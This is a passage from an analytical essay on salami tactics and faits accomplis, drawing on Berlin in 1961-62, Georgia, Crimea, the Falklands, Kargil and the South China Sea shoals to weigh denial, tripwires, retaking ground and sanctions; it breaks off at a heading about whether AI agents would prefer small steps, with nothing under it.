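In a television address on July 25, 1961, Kennedy said that the United States would not let the Soviets drive it out of Berlin, either gradually or by force, so he had evidently thought about salami tactics. His commitments are usually summarized as three essentials: the Western presence in West Berlin, Western access to it, and the freedom of its people. None of these covered movement between the eastern and western sectors, although the wartime agreements had placed the whole city under four-power control. On July 30, Senator J. William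 Fulbright said on television that he did not understand why the East Germans had not closed their border, since he thought they had a right to.

On August 12, 1961, East Germany announced that it was closing all but 13 of the 120 crossing points between East and West Berlin, and before dawn the next day its police and workers began putting up barbed wire. Some American officers drew up a plan to pull the wire down with bulldozers. Carter writes in *The U.S. Military Response to the 1960-1962 Berlin Crisis* that their commander, Brigadier General Frederick Hartel, overruled them because the East Germans had built the barrier a meter or two inside their own territory. American troops would have had to enter East Berlin to reach it, which would have made them the aggressors.

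For the Western powers, the Wall was a fait accompli in Altman's sense. They lost part of their claim to a say over the whole city without being consulted, and only they could escalate. East Berliners lost much more but had no army to contest the loss. Soviet tanks also moved into East Berlin, mainly to deter an uprising, but anyone who attacked the barrier might have faced them too.

Washington had plans for a blocked autobahn but none for East Germany closing the border against its own people. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reported a general view that the East Germans were bound to do it sooner or later. Kennedy reportedly said that "a wall is a hell of a lot better than a war." His government protested, and on August 20 a battle group of 1,500 soldiers drove up the autobahn to West Berlin. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, had opposed sending them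 because the city was indefensible anyway. But the convoy exercised the right of access and left Soviet guards to decide whether to stop it, and they let it through.

Kennedy's essentials thus did not cover the Wall, but that omission may not be why it was built. By some accounts, Khrushchev had already agreed to close the border before the speech. East Germany also had a pressing reason to act whatever Kennedy said, because it was losing its workers. The number of dentists in East Berlin, for example, had fallen from 700 to 380 in a year. The omission better explains why the West accepted the Wall than why East Germany built it.

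### Who may ask for papers at Friedrichstrasse?

Within about a week, East Germany had restricted foreigners and Allied personnel to a single crossing into East Berlin, at Friedrichstrasse, which the Americans named Checkpoint Charlie. The next dispute was over whether Western officials had to show identification. They had entered the Soviet sector without doing so since 1945, and American policy was to show papers only to Soviet officers. Showing them to an East German guard would have meant treating his government as the authority in East Berlin.

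On October 22 the guards stopped Allan Lightner, the senior American diplomat in the city, as he drove to the opera with his wife. He refused to show his papers, and a squad of armed American soldiers eventually walked him through. The guards could have stopped them only by shooting, so they stood aside. A Soviet officer, Lieutenant Colonel Lazarev, admitted that the East Germans had exceeded their authority and promised that it would not happen again, but it did on October 24 and 25.

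Clay had returned to Berlin in September as Kennedy's personal representative, and he had already asked for authority to send tanks through a closed crossing and hold a position on the other side. Kennedy approved a smaller version on October 18, in which two or three tanks would break the barrier and return at once, so that nobody would have to negotiate their withdrawal. The Americans never carried it out, but from October 25 they brought up tanks to support the jeeps that escorted officials through the checkpoint.

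On October 27 ten Soviet tanks moved up to the crossing. The next American escort would have had to drive past them, so Washington had to consider whether a secondary right was worth a battle. In a message to Clay published by the Atlantic Council, Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote that entry into East Berlin was "not a vital interest" justifying a determined use of force. He added that the United States had largely conceded the point by acquiescing in the Wall. Rusk was using one concession to justify another, as one would expect with salami tactics, although he was making the argument to a fellow American.

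The tanks faced each other for seventeen hours. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, used Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, to ask the Soviets to remove their tanks within a day. The Soviet tanks left on the morning of October 28, and the American tanks withdrew a little over an hour later.

Clay announced that the Soviet tanks had proved that East German sovereignty was a fiction. He was right that the Soviets had the final say, but East Germany still gained something at the checkpoint, because the American command stopped testing the crossing and asked official personnel to stay out of East Berlin. Afterwards, only uniformed soldiers continued to cross without showing papers.

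### Reserving the air, February 1962

In February 1962 the Soviets turned to the air corridors, where the West's rights were best defined. They told the Air Safety Center that they were reserving every altitude up to 7,000 feet in the Frankfurt corridor for three hours and twenty minutes on February 8. On February 9 they reserved everything up to 7,500 feet in the Hamburg and Hanover corridors for four hours. These figures come from a Reuters dispatch in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, *Soviet "Booking" Of Air Space Defied* (1962). Under the four-power rules, each flight was notified and cleared individually. The Soviets had often held air maneuvers in the corridors, but until then they had only informed the other powers, without asking them to stay out.

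On February 9 Clay flew through the Hamburg corridor during the reserved hours with West Berlin's mayor, Willy Brandt. The Western powers kept up normal civilian traffic and added military flights. Their pilots saw no Soviet military aircraft, which supports an Allied spokesman's view that the Soviets had reserved the hours to test the Western reaction.

The Soviets then reserved certain heights for part of the morning of February 12. The Associated Press' *Berlin Air Route Claim Rejected* (1962) reported a warning from Western sources that if the Allies gave way for a few hours, the Soviets would take "a bigger slice" of time and space next time, and so on until they could interfere whenever they liked. It also reported that Royal Air Force transports would fly at the reserved heights that morning. The three governments protested on February 13 and 15, and the Soviets replied on February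 17, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, but the reservations continued.

In private the Western response was less firm. The Allies sent civilian aircraft with military crews and no passengers through the reserved altitudes, but they moved at least four passenger flights to altitudes the Soviets had left open. Walter Dowling, the American ambassador in Bonn, objected in a cable of about February 19 (*Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*). He called moving the flights "an act of self-denial" that served Soviet purposes, and said that ten days of Soviet actions were producing a "massive erosion" of the Western position.

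Dowling thought the Soviets were building a public record to show that the existing procedures no longer kept flights safe, which they could then use to argue for closing the Air Safety Center and giving East Germany control of all flights to Berlin. That would also have had a drawback for the Soviets, whose officer at the center received notice of Western flights every day. Time's *The Troubled Sky* pointed out that this committed Moscow to tacitly recognizing the West's right to make them.

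Dowling wanted scheduled passenger flights to use the reserved altitudes, with fighter cover if necessary. He also wanted fighters to circle at the corridor entrances, so that the Soviets would be unsure whether they would come in. Outside Berlin, he suggested, Western fighters could escort Soviet-bloc airliners over Western Europe. He considered whether this would cause an escalation that hurt the West, but thought Western caution seemed to be encouraging Soviet escalation. The British and French would not agree. The telegram does not give their reasons, but the Gatow collision had shown why passengers might be kept out of such confrontations.

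Moving an airliner up a few thousand feet took almost no effort and might have saved everyone on board. But if the Allies did it every time, the Soviets would have gained the power to assign altitudes.

### Chaff, and the ceiling at 10,000 feet

On March 1 Rusk told Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, to protest that attempts to change the corridor procedures broke a mutual promise to avoid raising tensions (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1962). In a second message that evening, Rusk admitted that he was unsure what the Soviets intended (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1962). He noted that they had so far kept to limited threats and harassment, and suspected that they wanted to improve their position in the current talks and perhaps get a summit meeting.

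About March 9 Soviet aircraft began dropping chaff, strips of metal foil that confuse radar. Two days later, in Geneva, Rusk told the British foreign secretary, Lord Home, that this was "little short of the actual use of firearms." The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* also records that Charles Bohlen, one of Rusk's advisers, was surprised, because the Soviets usually tried to give their actions some appearance of legality. Reserving an altitude had at least resembled a safety measure, unlike dropping foil in front of an airliner's radar.

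By then the Soviets were also filing flight plans between 7,500 and 10,000 feet, where Western airliners normally flew. They had always treated the airspace over 10,000 feet as theirs. In March 1959 the Americans challenged this ceiling by sending a C-130 transport to Berlin at 25,000 feet, according to Time's *Ceiling Unlimited*. In April they rejected a Soviet complaint and reserved the right to fly higher whenever the weather or the aircraft required it, as Papers Past's *Flights to Berlin* reported. Although the United States denied that the ceiling existed, it mostly complied with it, and in 1962 Western aircraft still needed special permission to fly above it.

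The Soviets had claimed the space below 7,500 feet in February and begun to occupy the space between 7,500 and 10,000 feet in March. If they did both at once, Western aircraft would have no altitude left under the old 10,000-foot ceiling. Norstad asked for authority to fly above it when Soviet flights blocked the normal heights, and Kennedy approved the request the same day, March 11. The British had agreed to such flights only if the Soviets interfered with the normal commercial altitudes, which they now had. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* shows that Rusk recommended going ahead alone if London and Paris had not agreed by the following evening. Flying higher would again have left the Soviets to choose between interfering and giving up.

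Rusk and Home also considered several possible replies. Western flights could follow ten minutes behind Soviet ones at the same altitude, or coincide with them exactly. The Allies could delay the Polish airline's flights as much as the Soviets had delayed theirs, or buzz Soviet aircraft over the Atlantic. They chose none of these and agreed instead to confront the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, after dinner that evening. Gromyko reportedly said he knew nothing of any harassment. Rubenstein's *Kennedy*, retelling the news of March 14, says Kennedy warned publicly that day that such incidents could lead to "actions and counter-actions." Over the previous two days, Soviet military transports had flown in one corridor at the heights and times assigned to Allied airliners.

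By April 13, Berlin had gone nearly two weeks without harassment. The Press' *New Berlin Talks Next Week* (1962), citing the *New York Times*, reported that nobody in Washington knew why. One theory was that the Soviets wanted a calm period so that they could blame the West for ending it when American nuclear tests began later that month. The harassment also stopped shortly before new talks in Washington. Delay in those talks suited the West, which wanted to keep the existing arrangement. Rusk recalled in an interview held by the Digital Library of Georgia that he and Home saw no basis for a new agreement and had decided to "talk the matter to death" with Gromyko.

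Trauschweizer describes a different ending, in which the two sides agreed to keep the corridors open above 10,000 feet and allow no flights below. This is hard to reconcile with the American records from March, in which flying above 10,000 feet was an extra measure for when the Soviets blocked the usual altitudes. Such an agreement would also have given the Soviets much more than they had asked for in February. The contemporary reports support the simpler conclusion that the Soviets stopped without obtaining the right to reserve airspace, and that the West never found out which of its responses, if any, had persuaded them to stop.

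### Probes after 1962

The probes continued into 1963. Papers Past's *Protest Note* reported that in August 1962 a Soviet transport came within about 50 yards of a British airliner over Berlin, and the pilot had to swerve. In the autumn of 1963 the Soviets held up American convoys on the autobahn, once for about two days, over whether soldiers had to climb down from their trucks to be counted. The three Western powers responded with a written common procedure, which they sent to the Soviets, who accepted it in practice. This removed some of the uncertainty that had made the dispute possible.

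In March 1964 the Soviets claimed that direct flights from West Berlin to other European cities were an illegal use of the corridors, according to *Department of State Incoming Telegram* (1964). In September 1970 they closed two corridors for two hours before a large military exercise. *Air Corridor Pawns* (2019) reports that when the Allies protested, the Soviets used the excuse Schelling had described, blaming junior officers who they said had not realized the closure would cause trouble.

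### What historians dispute

Jenkins had no doubt that the small steps belonged to a single calculated policy for driving the West out of Berlin. American intelligence came close to this view in June 1959, when it forecast that the Soviets would raise the pressure gradually to bring the West back to the negotiating table. Steury describes a less consistent Khrushchev, who issued ultimatums and let them lapse, and who broke up the 1960 Paris summit instead of using it to press his case on Berlin. There is good evidence that the Soviets had a long-term aim of getting the Western garrisons out, but not that they fixed the steps in advance. The same steps could have come from a government that tried whatever seemed to carry little risk at the time.

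East German initiative may explain some of these steps, but not the whole series, since Ulbricht needed Soviet consent to close the border and Soviet crews flew the aircraft in 1962. Steury credits the historian Hope Harrison with showing that the Wall was almost entirely an East German project. For years Western scholars had concentrated on Khrushchev and overlooked Ulbricht, who needed to stop the flight of his population. For the checks at Friedrichstrasse, Trauschweizer finds it unclear whether Lazarev's promise was genuine and the East Germans broke it on their own, or whether Moscow had intended the checks to continue. Clay suspected that Ulbricht was acting with too little restraint. By one aide's account, Clay wanted to make Berlin dangerous enough for Khrushchev to rein Ulbricht in.

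If Ulbricht did start some of these steps, the usual picture of one challenger testing one defender is too simple. A Western threat aimed at Moscow would have worked only if Moscow could control him. On the Western side, Clay, Norstad, Rusk and the British also often wanted different things.

Historians also disagree about Clay. Rusk later called the tank standoff "silly" and blamed it on Clay's "macho inclinations," and Lawrence Freedman describes it as a contrived incident over a secondary issue. Trauschweizer replies that Kennedy knew of Clay's intentions beforehand and supported them because a show of force strengthened his position in negotiations. The records of October 14 and 18 support Trauschweizer on what Kennedy knew, but they do not settle whether the risk was worth taking.

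The role of nuclear weapons is harder to isolate. American analysts believed that growing numbers of missiles had made Khrushchev bolder. He stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany in the spring of 1959, then withdrew them that August. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned Kennedy that he could risk only small probes on the ground, and that if superior forces turned these back, he would have to choose between humiliation and nuclear war. That October Kennedy approved a series of escalating responses, starting with a platoon on the autobahn, followed by an embargo and division-sized attacks, and ending with the selective use of nuclear weapons.

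The Soviets began restricting Western trains in 1948, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, so the nuclear balance cannot be the main reason they chose small steps. Fear of a general war does help explain why both sides worked so hard to avoid firing the first shot. Officials could also draw opposite conclusions from the same balance. After the tank standoff, Clay wrote to former secretary of state Dean Acheson that the United States should seek a confrontation soon, because the military odds would favor it for only a short time longer. Kennedy, facing the same odds, decided against further provocations.

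## What stops small steps, and what has failed to

A defender can respond to small steps in four ways. It can make the gain hard to take or hold, which is called denial. It can station a tripwire, a small force that the challenger cannot advance without attacking. It can take back what it has lost. Or it can let the loss stand and punish the challenger elsewhere, for instance with sanctions. In Berlin the Western powers had a garrison and cared enough to supply a whole city by air. Later defenders have often had fewer troops near the disputed place, or less interest in it.

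### Denial in Georgia and Crimea

Denial deters a challenger by making him doubt that the step will succeed, even if he doesn't fear punishment. Brandon Colas, an American army officer, said on an Army War College podcast that a vigorous military response during a seizure is often enough to make it fail. Maass advises defenders to watch likely targets closely, fortify the important points and plan to slow an invader down. He recommends doing much of this openly, so that the challenger takes it into account before acting. If a defended post stands in the way, the challenger has to decide whether to shoot first.

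Georgia had few means of stopping Russia in 2008. Russia had for years subsidized the budget of South Ossetia, a separatist region of Georgia, and given its residents Russian passports. In August, after separatist attacks, the Georgian president, Mikheil Saakashvili, ordered an assault on the region. Russian troops defeated Georgia's much smaller army in five days and occupied both South Ossetia and Abkhazia, another separatist region. Russia then recognized both as independent states.

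Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia was brute force against the Georgian army and a fait accompli toward the United States. The United States flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but Defense Secretary Robert Gates said he saw no reason to abandon 45 years of avoiding a military confrontation with Russia.

Maass notes that the occupying troops then became known locally for moving the border fences forward at night. To stop them, Georgia would have had to guard the whole line against the army that had just beaten it, for strips of land that nobody would start a war over.

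In Crimea, Russia relied on speed and disguise. In February 2014, after protests drove Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, from office, soldiers in unmarked uniforms set up checkpoints between the peninsula and the mainland. They quickly seized the parliament, the airports and the military bases. Vladimir Putin said they were local self-defense groups who might have bought their uniforms in shops. He admitted that Russian servicemen had backed them only after Russia had annexed Crimea.

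Ukraine had troops in Crimea, but they could not block Russia's takeover because the new government in Kyiv had ordered them not to resist. The government had no American military support and feared that sending reinforcements would give Russia a pretext for a larger invasion. By Colas's account, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with only one Ukrainian casualty.

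That spring, similar forces seized government buildings in Donetsk and Luhansk, in the eastern region known as the Donbas. This time Ukraine fought, and kept roughly two-thirds of the two provinces. Its resistance probably limited the loss, though Russia may also have wanted the Donbas less than Crimea. The fighting killed about 14,000 people over the next eight years.

### Did acceptance in 2014 lead to the invasion of 2022?

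Ceasefire agreements signed in Minsk in 2014 and 2015 reduced the fighting in the Donbas without settling who would govern it. CEPA, a think tank that studies European security, published a commentary before the 2022 invasion arguing that the drawn-out talks helped the Russian-backed forces consolidate their control. On February 21, 2022, Putin recognized the two separatist regions as independent, as Russia had done with separatist regions in Georgia. Three days later Russian forces attacked Ukraine from several directions and advanced on Kyiv, using brute force to try to subdue the whole country rather than take another small part of it.

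Russia's earlier gains probably contributed to its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, for two reasons. The consequences for Russia had been bearable in 2008 and again in 2014, so Putin could expect them to be bearable a third time. Crimea also gave Russia a base from which its troops overran much of southern Ukraine in the first days of the war. The second reason is firmer because it does not depend on guessing what Putin believed.

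But Western governments responded to Russia's seizures of Ukrainian territory in 2014 by imposing sanctions and helping to train the Ukrainian army, which was much stronger by 2022. The seizures also turned many Ukrainians against Russia and removed some of the regions friendliest to Moscow from Ukraine's electorate. Putin may therefore have invaded because small steps had failed to bring Ukraine back under Russian influence, rather than because they had worked so well.

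It is unclear what a firmer response to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 would have been. Retaking Crimea by force would have risked war with a nuclear power. Heavier sanctions and earlier arms deliveries to Ukraine were more realistic, and they might have led Putin to expect heavier losses from a larger invasion. But the United States threatened severe sanctions before the 2022 invasion, and Putin went ahead anyway. The weak response to Crimea probably made that invasion easier and more tempting, but there is no good evidence that a stronger one would have prevented it.

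### The argument over tripwires

Schelling gave the classic account of a tripwire when he asked what the few thousand Western troops in Berlin could do against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, in a way that would force their governments to keep fighting. A tripwire force is too small to hold the ground, but it is supposed to convince the challenger that taking the ground will bring a larger war.

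Altman thinks tripwires are often the best way to deter faits accomplis, and he calls the absence of a Japanese force on the Senkakus a serious vulnerability. But he warns that placing a tripwire can be a provocation, and even a fait accompli itself. An ally's troops may not be enough to deter the challenger, and the risk of using American troops may not be worth taking. Maass prefers forces that improve the local defense. He approves of NATO's 2016 decision to send battalions to Poland and the Baltic states, especially if the battalions can do more than signal that help will come later.

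The strongest criticism of tripwire forces comes from Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*. They doubt that the deaths of a few soldiers commit a government to fight. German submarines attacked two American destroyers in October 1941, killing 126 Americans, and President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing troops there in 1983 and 1993. They also argue that an attacker who expects a response may still go ahead if he can win before it arrives and then defend what he has taken.

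Their main example is Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim estimated up to 20,000, compared with 60,000 in the entire South Korean army, and Stalin refused. By that autumn the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, insisting on a quick victory because the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses." The United States intervened within days of the attack that June, so the threat behind the tripwire was real, but it had not deterred Stalin.

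The communists had also won the civil war in China, and the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. In January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defense perimeter that appeared to leave out South Korea. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen, and that Stalin still worried about American intervention. They do not claim that the troop withdrawal alone caused the war.

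They make a similar argument about Belgium in 1914. German generals expected Britain to enter the war eventually but thought its army would arrive too late to matter. So a token British force in Belgium would not have worried them, but a force large enough to delay their advance on Paris might have. The argument is plausible, but nobody can test it.

Reiter and Poast point out that the Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, even as a contingency. They conclude that the garrison there had no attack to deter. A defender of Schelling could answer that governments seldom plan operations they already consider too dangerous. The lack of plans weakens Berlin as evidence for tripwires but does not show that the garrison was useless.

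The two sides disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind. Reiter and Poast use "fait accompli" for any rapid conquest that finishes before reinforcements arrive, including the conquest of all South Korea. Altman uses it for a limited gain by a challenger who hopes to avoid war. A few hundred soldiers will not deter a general who has already decided to fight a war, but they may well deter a challenger who wants an island without a fight, because he would have to start the shooting himself. The Korean case is therefore a good reason not to rely on a tripwire against an invasion, but a weaker reason to leave an island without a garrison.

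Recent challengers have preferred land without a garrison, as Colas also stresses. This fits the view that even small forces help, but it doesn't prove it, because states tend to garrison the places they care about most.

### Would the public demand a war?

The political scientists Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave tested whether the presence of American troops makes Americans more willing to go to war. In their first experiment, described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018), they recruited 1,200 people online and showed each five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. The scenarios varied randomly in 15 ways, so the researchers could estimate how much each factor changed support for American intervention.

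| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the victim country | No troops | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there | No troops | +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | No approval | +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
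| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 |

Having troops in the country had a small effect, and a larger force had no more effect than a smaller one. But the attacker in these scenarios had not hit the American troops, so the experiment left out the event that is supposed to set off a tripwire. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (Musgrave and Ward, 2021) reports two further experiments that included such attacks. They raised support for escalation only modestly, apparently more because people wanted revenge than because they worried about their country's reputation.

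These results count against the idea that a tripwire makes war automatic, but they are weaker evidence about deterrence. People may react differently to real deaths than to deaths described in a survey, and a president may order retaliation before anyone has polled the public. The challenger also has to act on his own estimate of the risk. Even a one-in-five chance of war with the United States may be more than he will accept for an islet.

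Other research is more favorable to stationing troops. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism makes it hard for a government to abandon even a small force. In *Being There* (2017), Gartzke and Kagotani used data since the Second World War and found that deterrence failed less often for American allies when a larger share of American military capability was on their territory, and more often when a larger share was nearby but outside the country. They read this as evidence that troops in the country signal commitment, but such troops can also fight, so the finding does not show whether they deter as a tripwire or by denial.

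### A ship on one shoal and nothing on the other

The South China Sea offers a comparison between a disputed reef with a tripwire and one without. In May 1999 the Philippines ran an old landing ship, the BRP Sierra Madre, aground on Second Thomas Shoal in the Spratlys, and has kept a small detachment of marines on board since. The grounding was itself a fait accompli. China says Manila has repeatedly promised to tow the ship away, which Manila denies. The marines could not hold off the Chinese navy for long, but a US defense treaty with the Philippines covers armed attacks on Philippine forces and public vessels.

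China has interfered with the boats that supply the marines, but it has never stormed the ship. In June 2024 Chinese crews carrying knives and axes stopped a resupply mission, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The two governments reached a provisional arrangement on resupply the following month, but they disagree about what it requires. Experts quoted in *China Coast Guard thwarts Philippine illegal resupply attempt around Ren'ai Jiao* (Fan, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, say that Manila must report each mission in advance and get China's permission. Manila has denied agreeing to any such condition.

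The arrangement came under strain in 2026. In July the crews of a Chinese speedboat and a Philippine dinghy came to blows at the shoal, as Dang (2026) reported in *Chinese and Philippine maritime forces clash at Second Thomas Shoal*. On September 24 Chinese vessels stopped a supply boat. The Philippine Coast Guard said that dangerous maneuvers had prevented the delivery but that there had been no collision or injuries, according to AsiaOne's *Philippines accuses China of obstructing resupply mission in South China Sea* (2026). This was the first mission China had blocked since 2024, according to Venzon's (2026) *Philippines Says China Blocked Sea Mission, First Since 2024*, which suggests that the arrangement had mostly held until then.

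A delivery got through to the marines on October 21. Xinhua's *China Coast Guard monitors latest Philippine resupply activity at Ren'ai Jiao* (2026) reported that it took place "with approval from the Chinese side" and that the coast guard checked the vessel and watched the whole operation. If Manila comes to ask permission every time, China will have gained control over access to the shoal without touching the ship. The garrisons in West Berlin were also vulnerable to an opponent controlling access to them.

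Scarborough Shoal, farther north, has no grounded ship. In April 2012 a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen there, and Chinese government vessels intervened. The Philippine ships left in June, under what Manila understood to be an agreement that both sides would withdraw. The Chinese vessels stayed, and China has controlled access to the shoal ever since.

China's presence at Scarborough Shoal is growing. Sato (2026), in *Occupational Risk?*, counted 516 Chinese coast guard ship-days there in 2024, 1,099 in 2025, and 933 in the first half of 2026 alone, where one ship present for one day is one ship-day. China has also placed buoys, floating barriers and a temporary research structure at the shoal. The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal* described these objects as part of China's long history of expanding its physical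 footprint in Philippine waters. In July 2026, China and the Philippines clashed at the shoal on two successive days, and the Chinese coast guard used water cannon, according to Wang (2026), in *Beijing and Manila trade blame over second day of Scarborough Shoal clashes*.

The tripwire seems to have worked better. The Philippines still holds the shoal where it has marines but has lost control of Scarborough, where it relied on visiting ships. Two cases are too few to show that the marines made the difference, however, and China may have wanted Scarborough more. The tripwire also had to be in place before China took control. If the Philippines tried to ground a ship at Scarborough today, it would have to get past the Chinese coast guard, and it would be the side changing the status quo.

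### Taking it back: the Falklands and Kargil

Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on April 2, 1982. Britain had fewer than a hundred marines there, who surrendered after a brief fight. None died, because the Argentine forces had orders to avoid killing them. A challenger can sometimes overrun a tripwire without causing the deaths that are supposed to bring on a war.

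Argentina's military government did not expect Britain to fight for the islands. Onishi lists its reasons: Britain had more important concerns, it was shrinking its navy, and the islands were thousands of miles from home. The junta also hoped that the United States would stay neutral and restrain Britain. It was so confident that it had prepared no defense against a British attempt to retake the islands. The junta did not believe American officials, who repeatedly warned that Britain was preparing to fight, that Argentina would lose and that Washington would take Britain's side.

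The junta had also made retreat difficult for itself. It had originally planned to expel the British garrison and officials, withdraw the landing force and negotiate. But the occupation was so popular at home that the junta's leader promised Argentina would never leave. After that, giving up the islands would probably have brought down the government.

Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands by June 14. The war over a territory of about 1,800 people killed 255 British servicemen, 649 Argentines and three islanders, and Britain lost six ships. The British response is hard to justify by the value of the islands alone, but British leaders also cared about the islanders' wishes and about what other governments would conclude if the seizure stood. Afterwards Britain also paid for denial, building a large airfield and stationing a much stronger garrison there.

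The Falklands War stayed small partly because Argentina had no means of attacking Britain itself and Britain did not bomb the Argentine mainland. Britain fought around the islands, although it sank the cruiser General Belgrano outside the exclusion zone it had declared, killing 323 men. The United States helped Britain without sending troops, and no other country joined the fighting. Britain also had no further demands once it had the islands back.

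The Kargil conflict of 1999 was more dangerous because India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons. *Threading the Needle*, a study of coercion between nuclear powers, describes how, in February and March, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and slipped into unoccupied Indian outposts in the mountains. By May they were 8 to 12 kilometers inside Indian-held territory and overlooked the highway that supplied Indian troops farther north. Pakistan's planners seem to have expected that India could not retake the heights and would not dare to widen the war, and that other countries would then step in to end it.

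India decided to drive the intruders out without crossing the Line of Control. At first it used only infantry, because ministers worried that air strikes would cause escalation. On May 25 it let the air force join in, with orders to stay on the Indian side. The first assault on Tololing, a ridge in the Kargil sector, failed, but Indian troops took the ridge in June and captured Tiger Hill, another important height, on July 4. That same day, after Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif had flown to Washington to ask for help ending the conflict, Pakistan announced that it would withdraw its remaining forces.

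India attacked uphill at high altitude, and its official count was 527 dead. Estimates of Pakistan's losses range from several hundred to several thousand. India has since kept troops on the heights through the winter, which is expensive and has given many soldiers frostbite.

*Threading the Needle* attributes the outcome to India's ability to win within limits that Pakistan could recognize and to retaliate if Pakistan used nuclear weapons. Each country had an estimated eight warheads, and Pakistan could not have destroyed India's in a first strike. Sharif therefore had to choose between withdrawing and a wider war that he expected to lose. But this result depended on the fighting, because if India had failed to take Tololing, it would have had to choose between accepting the loss and escalating.

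The study's other cases suggest that such successes are rare. Of 13 coercive threats between nuclear powers that relied on a limited conventional victory, five succeeded by its count. India's next attempt failed. After militants attacked its parliament in December 2001, India massed its army on the border and demanded that Pakistan extradite suspects and stop supporting militants. This time India had no limited operation that could achieve its aims, and Pakistan did not give in to its main demands.

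In both the Falklands and Kargil, the challenger took the ground with little trouble, so it had judged the local situation correctly. But it underestimated the losses the defender would accept to retake that ground. The ground also had clear boundaries, a coastline in the Falklands and the Line of Control in Kargil, which let the defender reverse the seizure without threatening the challenger's own territory. Crimea had clear boundaries too, but Ukraine could not have retaken it in 2014.

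### What sanctions did after Crimea

A defender who punishes a challenger elsewhere doesn't need troops near the disputed place. Maass recommends having many such options, including economic measures, cyber operations and even a fait accompli against an unrelated interest of the challenger. In an example that Colas calls speculation, the United States cuts visas for Chinese students in response to Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Such threats may be easier to believe than a threat of war over a reef.

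After Russia annexed Crimea, the other members of the G8, a group of large economies, suspended it indefinitely. The United States and the European Union imposed several rounds of sanctions, and Russia embargoed European farm products in response. Maass reports that Dmitry Medvedev, then the Russian prime minister, put the damage from the sanctions at over $100 billion by late 2015.

The figure is difficult to interpret because the price of oil, Russia's main export, fell from about $100 a barrel in August 2014 to under $40 by the end of 2015, which did a great deal of damage on its own. Maass points out that Putin could not have foreseen this fall when he made his decision, so he probably expected the sanctions to hurt less than they did. A punishment that turns out worse than a challenger expected may make him more cautious next time, but it cannot have deterred him beforehand.

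In Maass's model, a punishment must be larger to deter a challenger when nobody can reverse the gain. Suppose the challenger values the gain at 100, needs to spend 5 to take it, and is sure that the defender will retaliate. If retaliation cannot undo the gain, the punishment must exceed 95 to deter him. If there is an even chance that he will lose what he took, a punishment above 45 is enough. Sanctions therefore work best alongside some means of denying or reversing the gain, and there was no such means in Crimea. Putin also valued the peninsula highly. It secured the naval base at Sevastopol, and his approval rating rose by about 20 points after the annexation.

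The sanctions failed to get Crimea back, and it is less clear whether they prevented something worse. Russian-backed forces did not seize the rest of southern Ukraine in 2014 and 2015, partly because of Ukrainian resistance and perhaps also because of the prospect of heavier sanctions. Putin may also not have planned to go further at that point. If the sanctions did restrain him, they no longer did by 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion.

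### Too small to guard, and too small to fight over

The best time to stop a small step is usually before it happens, but such steps tend to be aimed at things the defender does not value enough to protect in advance. Maass regards this as the basic dilemma of deterring salami tactics. India left its outposts near Kargil empty because holding them through the winter was miserable and seemed unnecessary. Britain was trying to save money when Argentina invaded the Falklands. Both decisions were reasonable at the time, and a government that guarded all such places would waste most of the money it spent on them.

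Guarding everything can also cause problems. Reiter and Poast, who argue for larger deployments, acknowledge that an ally that feels well protected may take more risks. The other side may also see a new garrison on disputed land as the first step in a series of small territorial gains.

A defender can also go wrong by treating every minor act as the start of a campaign. Suppose one of ten incidents is the first step in a campaign that would take 100 units of value from the defender, and the other nine are accidents or isolated grabs worth almost nothing. If the defender loses 15 units each time it resists forcefully, resisting all ten means losing 150, more than the campaign would have taken. If the defender loses only 5 units with a milder response that works just as well, the total is 50. This is a good argument for Maass's punishments, which are varied and less burdensome for the defender,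 provided they stop the serious challenger.

A government that assumes the worst about its rivals will see serious challengers everywhere. Maass says people have often stretched the comparison with Munich, though he also thinks Hitler's early gains show how small concessions can add up. In 1956 the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, compared Nasser to the dictators of the 1930s and went to war over the Suez Canal. American and Soviet pressure soon forced Britain and France to stop.

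Responding with force is most dangerous when the challenger wants the defender to overreact. In August 2008 the separatist attacks in South Ossetia were small enough for Georgia to ignore, though no government would have wanted to. Saakashvili answered with a full assault, and Putin used it to justify the invasion in which Georgia lost both South Ossetia and Abkhazia.

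## Whether AI agents would prefer small steps

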